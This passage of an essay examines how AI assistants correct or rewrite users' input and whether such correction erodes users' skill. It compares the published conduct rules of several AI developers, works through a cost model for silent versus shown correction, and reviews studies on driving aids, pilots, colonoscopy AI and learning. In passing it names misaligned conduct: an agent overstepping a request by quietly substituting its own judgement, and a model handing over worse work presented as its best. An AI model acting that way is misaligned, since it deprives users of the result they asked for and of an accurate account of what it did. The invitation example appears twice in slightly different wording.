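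Rewriting may also get in the way of learning how to use the model. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the total gain. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, for instance by writing 24% more words. They did this by trial and error, which works poorly if a hidden program changes the words before they reach the image generator. A user who deletes "sunset" and still gets a sunset cannot tell whether the image generator ignored the change or GPT-4 put the sunset back. The experiment did not separate this effect from the damage that rewriting did to each prompt.

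### Suggestions that move the writer

Showing the user every proposed word prevents that kind of confusion, but the result may still not be what the user would have said. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that was based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and set up to argue for one side. Both their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side.

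Those suggestions were slanted on purpose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested ordinary ones in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles and saved them less time than they saved the Americans.

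The writers could have ignored all of these suggestions, so none was an override. Warnings may not help much either. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that telling participants about an assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence on their attitudes. A writer may check whether a suggested sentence is acceptable without asking whether it is what they were about to write.

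Unlike correcting a spelling, rephrasing an argument may change the writer's opinion, so an assistant that has only noticed a possible mistake has good reason to correct it and leave the surrounding text unchanged.

### What developers tell their models

Several AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these cover some of the same ground.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its general-access Claude models, tells the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants the repair done in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object, but should then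 do it the user's way. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so rather than hand over something worse and pass it off as its best work.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version includes the guidelines "Highlight possible misalignments" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Under the second, the model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking. Often that means attempting the task and stating its assumptions. Both rules are guidelines, the weakest kind in the document, so a developer or user can override them. For example, a company whose program needs only the corrected text can turn off the comments.

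In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft is asking for comments on the draft, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and it requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These priorities count against a model that quietly substitutes its own judgement to get a job done, but they concern much larger dangers than a misspelling and don't settle whether a model should silently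 fix a comma.

### One invitation under three sets of rules

Suppose a user gives an AI agent a draft invitation and tells it to correct the spelling and send the invitation to 40 guests. The draft contains "recieve" and gives the date as Tuesday 9 December 2026, but 9 December 2026 is a Wednesday.

Suppose a user asks a model to correct the spelling in a text that contains "recieve" and "Tuesday the 9th", but the 9th is a Wednesday. Correcting "recieve" is an easy decision, because the user asked for spelling corrections and hardly anyone means to write it that way. The date is harder, because the user may have meant Tuesday the 8th or Wednesday the 9th, and the text doesn't show which. Every word in the date is spelled correctly, so a spelling corrector wouldn't flag it, and changing it would go beyond the request.

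| Rules | What they suggest about the date | If the user doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leave it as written and point it out | Get on with whatever can be undone, and hold back the sending |
| OpenAI | Point it out, and ask because a wrong guess is costly | Fill in small details, but limit the effects outside |
| Microsoft (draft) | Leave the choice to the person | Leave the task unfinished |

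These are readings of general principles, and a model trained on them may behave differently. All three count against picking a date and sending the invitations without telling the user. They differ more when the user is away. Microsoft's draft comes closest to making an unsent invitation an acceptable result. OpenAI's rules most encourage an agent to carry on, so what it does depends on whether it treats the date as a detail. If it does, it could send the invitation with "Wednesday 9 December" and tell the user afterwards what it had assumed. That would follow the guideline on stating assumptions, but the guests would already have an invitation that might give the wrong date.

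The rules also differ if the user has said "return only the corrected text" and will send the invitation themselves. That instruction can override OpenAI's guideline on pointing out problems, and the model would then return the wrong date without comment. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model has to weigh the instruction against the user's wish to have guests turn up on the right day, and it seems more likely to add a short note below the text. The note is plainly better if a person reads the reply, but if a program pastes the reply straight into an email, the note would end up in the invitation.

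### Correct silently, show the correction, or ask

Invented numbers show how the choice depends on the situation. Suppose that a wrong correction costs the user 100 points if they don't notice it, and 3 points if they notice it and undo it. Reading a note about a correction costs 0.5, and answering a question costs 2. Users never notice silent corrections, but they catch nine in ten of the wrong ones that come with a note. If the correction is right with probability $p$, the expected costs are

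$$\text{silent}=100(1-p),\qquad \text{shown}=0.5+(1-p)(0.9\times 3+0.1\times 100),\qquad \text{ask}=2$$

| Situation | Correct silently | Correct and show | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% likely to be right | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 95% likely to be right | 5 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 95% likely to be right, and nobody can undo it | 5 | 5.5 | 2 |

A language model should silently correct a misspelling like "recieve". It should show the user a correction that is probably right and that the user can still reverse, as DWIM does in trusting mode. When the action can't be reversed, such as sending an invitation, a note afterwards takes time to read and changes nothing, so the model should ask first unless the correction is more than 98% likely to be right.

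The table assumes that the model notices the problem and knows how likely its correction is to be right. The evidence on noticing is discouraging. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on real programming tasks with some of the necessary information removed. Agents that asked a simulated user for the missing information solved considerably more tasks. But the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they could not reliably ask at the right time.

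Models have also tended to ask too little. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations between people with conversations between people and language models. The models were a third as likely as people to initiate clarification, and early misunderstandings predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer ones may notice more, but they would still need to judge how many questions a user will put up with.

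A user who gets a question about every odd word will soon answer without reading, so the 2-point penalty for asking a question will grow. Sarter and Woods raised a similar objection to cockpits that would question the pilot's commands. DWIM's timed question is a good compromise, because the user has to act only to stop a correction. This works when the user is watching the terminal, but an agent working overnight would treat a sleeping user's silence as approval.

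Grouping doubts into one question makes asking much less disruptive. When the user pasted in a column of 20,000 genes, Excel could have asked once whether "SEPT1" was a date, rather than asking about each gene. Every other entry in the column would have helped indicate that the question was worth asking.

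## Does being corrected erode the user's skill?

A writer whose program has corrected "recieve" for ten years may misspell the word on paper. They may have forgotten the spelling, may never have learned it, or may know it but have stopped checking. People call all three deskilling, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Forgetting, never learning, and not looking

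A learned skill can fade from disuse. To show this, a researcher has to test people without the aid before they start using it, test them again months later, and compare them with similar people who never had it.

A beginner may instead fail to learn the skill, because the assistant corrects errors the beginner would have learned from. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign beginners to practise with or without the assistant and then test everyone without it. The test should come at least a day after practice, because people can do well at the end of a session and forget most of what they learned overnight.

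Attention can also fall while the aid is on, as when drivers looked away more after a month of lane centring. They may still have the skill, in which case they miss things while the aid is on but do as well as ever once they know it is off.

Occasional correction should cause less forgetting than automation that does the whole task. A driver whose steering aid acts 3% of the time still steers for the other 97%, while an autopilot leaves a pilot almost no steering to do. But because corrections come when the user errs, they may remove most of the user's practice at recovering from errors. A programmer whose assistant fixes every off-by-one error still writes plenty of loops but no longer has to find those errors.

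### When the steering aid switches off

Thirty-two licensed drivers steered a simulated car along an empty single-lane road, once without help and once with each of four steering aids. Two aids pulled the wheel continuously towards the middle of the lane, one twice as hard as the other. The other two acted only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the middle. Near the end of each drive, just before a bend, the researchers switched the aid off without warning.

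| Steering aid | Furthest from the middle in a similar bend, aid on | Furthest from the middle after the aid switched off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Acts beyond half a metre | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Acts beyond half a metre, then guides the car back to the middle | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The aid that helped drivers most while it was on left them driving worst when it stopped, and it was the only aid that left them significantly worse than in unaided driving. This is an aftereffect, in which people briefly keep steering as if the wheel were still pulling. The drivers soon adapted. Each drive lasted only about seven minutes, so the experiment can't show what years with such an aid would do to a driver's skill.

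Most drivers didn't notice when the aids that acted only beyond half a metre were switched off. With the simpler of these two aids, the car was that far out just 2.8% of the time. This is a good sign for skill, but, as with stall protection, people may not realise the aid has gone. Drivers found the weaker continuous aid more satisfying than the simpler occasional one, so a carmaker that goes by customers' first impressions may well choose the continuous kind, which has the aftereffect.

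De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, had already argued that a car should help only when the driver leaves acceptable limits. They worried that drivers who always felt the correct steering through their hands might slowly lose the ability to steer by eye, but acknowledged that they had little evidence from driving.

A close example is an experiment in which 60 people without a driving licence practised keeping to a lane in a simulator. One group's seat vibrated whenever the car was more than half a metre from the middle of the lane, and another group's vibrated whenever it was closer than that. In later tests without vibrations, the learners who had been alerted only when they strayed did better than those who had felt vibrations when on course. That group's lead over people who had practised without any vibrations shrank once the vibrations stopped,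 so the experiment shows no harm from occasional feedback and no clear lasting benefit. The vibrations were also only warnings, so the learners still had to steer back themselves. Automatic correction would have taken that practice away.

### Help during practice, trouble afterwards

The worry about continuous help comes from research on how people learn movements. According to the guidance hypothesis, extra help or feedback improves performance during practice but harms it afterwards, because learners come to depend on the help and neglect the cues they will need later.

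De Winter and Dodou describe a classic test by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in which people learned to move a lever to a target position they couldn't see. For one group, a physical block stopped the lever at the right place in 83% of practice attempts. A second group had the block in half of its early attempts, then in a third, and finally in 16%. Nobody missed with the block in place, but without it the first group made larger errors than the second, especially after a night's sleep and when the target moved.

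The block was a hard limit that also marked the exact answer, so this worrying result may not extend to every assistant with a hard limit. When a filter keeps a car inside its lane, the driver still chooses where in the lane to be and keeps practising that part.

Later studies have also failed to support the general hypothesis. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect from giving learners feedback less often, whether they were tested during practice or later. They also concluded that the studies were far too small. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled 37 studies and estimated the benefit of less feedback at 0.21 standard deviations in delayed tests and 0.06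 in immediate ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people who learned a new arm movement with the help of sounds remembered it better if they had heard the sounds more often, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Most of this work concerns information about a movement, not forces that change it. The results on forces are mixed. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, people practised tracing curves with a device that either enlarged or reduced their errors. Those who had practised with enlarged errors later traced more accurately than those who had practised with reduced errors, but no better than people who had practised with neither. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, however, a joystick that guided children's hands helped them learn to steer a real wheelchair. The researchers suggest that guidance teaches people when to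 act, such as when to begin a turn, which may partly explain why the results differ.

*Haptic training* (2021), a review of such methods, found the same pattern. Forces that improved performance benefited beginners and helped people learn timing, while forces that made the task harder helped people learn positions. If that is right, Winstein's lever was close to the worst case for guidance, because the task was only to learn a position.

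### Blocking a push without replacing it

Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2018), in *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance*, tested something much closer to a safety filter. People moved a robot arm from side to side to control a cart on a screen, and had to swing a pendulum hanging from the cart until it stood upright, then balance it there. Up to 100 times a second, the program predicted what the person's push would do over a short period and accepted it only if

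$$\int_{t}^{t+T}\frac{dJ}{d\lambda}\,dt\ \le\ 0$$

Here $J$ is a cost that rises with the pendulum's distance from upright and with the effort used, $T$ is the length of the prediction, and $dJ/d\lambda$ is the rate at which the cost changes if the push is applied instead of no push. A push that would bring the pendulum closer to upright by any route therefore goes through. If the program rejects a push, the robot carries on as if nobody had pushed. The robot never makes the right movement for the person, so the person can still fail.

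Twenty-eight people made 90 attempts each, in three sets of 30. Eighteen had the filter during the second set, while the other ten practised without it throughout. Nobody had it in the third set, so its results reflect unassisted skill. The pendulum's average distance from upright fell more in the group that had used the filter (p = 0.03). The share of successful attempts doubled from 14% to 28% across all participants, with no significant difference between the groups.

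A fuller report, *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019), adds a second experiment with 53 people and a simpler filter. This filter accepted a push only if it roughly matched the direction computed by an automatic controller. People succeeded in 79% of attempts with the filter on and 35% without it. Twenty people practised with it and 13 without, and a week later both groups tried again unaided.

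The two groups didn't differ in how long they balanced the pendulum or how quickly they got it upright. The average error was 0.621 for those who had practised with the filter and 0.629 for the others, a difference of about 1% that was just significant (p = 0.0499). However, that test treated 990 attempts from 33 people as independent. A second analysis that accounted for who made each attempt found no overall difference on any of the four measures. On one measure, the filter group started the second session ahead and the others caught up.

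The benefit to skill was small and depended on how it was measured. Kalinowska and colleagues also write that such a filter can avoid the loss of skill that comes with long use of automation, but this is untested, because neither experiment followed anyone for more than about a week. The filter was also given the goal, an upright pendulum. A filter that only enforces limits couldn't have distinguished a helpful push from an unhelpful one.

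In the maze study by Chaubey and colleagues, people who began with the controller were slower when they later steered alone, which is weak evidence that correction may erode skill. The pendulum results, however, show no sign that blocking bad commands during practice stops people from learning.

### Pilots

Evidence from aids that do most of a task can show how extensive help affects a user's skill, but it probably overstates the effect of occasional correction.

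In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation taken away. Only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off, yet the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart. The researchers then simulated blocked air probes, the kind of fault that began the trouble on Air France Flight 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off four to 13 times.

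It is hard to say how much of this was forgetting, because the researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group with less automation, and three of the 16 said they had never had much training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings. Some of it probably came from a habit of not following along. Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56).

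*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about pilots' manual flying skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown manually from basic instruments, and long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. These results may be compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, whereas this larger study averaged every deviation. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and would get little practice at landing even without autopilots, so the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of making fewer flights.

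### Endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. All 19 doctors were experienced.

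Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This study does not prove that experts lose skills to AI, though it is the one people cite most often as proof. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, and the patients or the workload could have changed in those months. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the AI improved detection, something other than fading skill was lowering the rates. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to spot a growth. Doctors who had got used to a marker on the screen may have been looking less carefully without it.

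### Students and programmers

The evidence on beginners is firmer because it comes from a randomized experiment. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

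During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without help, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with books, while the hinting version made no significant difference. The exam came directly after the practice, so the study doesn't show how long the harm lasts. It also used GPT-4, which is now a very old model. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, but pupils could copy from it even more easily.

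In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers learned a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, but they didn't finish significantly faster than the others. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code.

The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the task, and the typical programmer with it ran into one. This fits the idea that people learn from errors a machine would have prevented, though the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better in the quiz than those who handed the work over to it, but they chose to work that way, so they may have been more eager to learn. The study covers a single session with a quiz straight afterwards,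 so it can't show whether the assistant's users would catch up after working with the library for a month.

### Does the skill still matter?

Some skills aren't worth keeping, because nobody will need them and practising them takes time away from other things. None of the 16 pilots practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer, and an airline whose aircraft carry several independent navigation systems might reasonably decide to let its pilots lose that skill.

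The reply is much weaker when the aid can fail suddenly and the same fault makes the task harder, as on Flight 447. The pilot then needs the skill within seconds. A programmer whose assistant stops working can usually wait an hour or switch to another one.

An aid may also replace less of the skill than it seems to. The AI in a colonoscopy can mark only what the camera sees, so a doctor who moves the camera carelessly will miss growths with or without the software. Users also need some of the skill to judge the corrections. Although fewer people may need to write code by hand now, a user who can't tell what a 60-line change does won't be able to notice that it removed something they wanted. Shen and Tamkin's assisted group did worst on the questions about finding faults.

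### Practising without the aid, and fading it out

The simplest remedy is regular practice with the aid off. *Flying the Needles* supports this by linking recent practice to greater accuracy, although the pilots were not assigned different amounts of practice. The practice also has to be varied. Pilots who told Casner and colleagues that they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training coped no better than other pilots with the simulated failures, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults.

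The aid can also fade as the user improves. Marchal-Crespo, McHughen and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level*, had people steer a simulated wheelchair along a line with a wheel that corrected their errors. After each time step, the program updated the strength of the correction:

$$G_{i+1}=f\,G_i+g\,\lvert e_i\rvert$$

$G_i$ is the current strength of the help, $e_i$ is the steering error, $f$ is a number below 1 that makes the help fade, and $g$ sets how much errors increase it. With invented values of 0.9 for $f$ and 2 for $g$, a learner who is always 0.2 metres off the line ends up with a strength of 4, one who is always 0.05 metres off ends up with 1, and a perfect driver ends up with no help.

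Among the 30 younger adults, those who had trained with the fading correction had improved more a week later than those who had trained alone. The evidence is thin, because the result was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Among the people over 65, the difference was not significant overall, though it was for those who started out least skilled. The experiment compared fading help with no help, so it can't show that the fading mattered. De Winter and Dodou cite another experiment in which people learned to steer better with help as needed than with fixed help.

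A designer can't phase out a safety limit as the driver gains skill, because even a skilled driver may fall asleep. But the assistant can gradually help less within that limit. A steering aid could let a practised driver drift further from the middle of the lane before it acts, and still keep the car on the road.

With text and code, an assistant can give a hint instead of the correction, as the second chatbot did for the Turkish pupils. It might point out the faulty line and let the programmer fix it. This would frustrate somebody in a hurry. The assistant can ask whether the user is trying to learn or only wants the function to work, since it usually can't tell from "fix this function".
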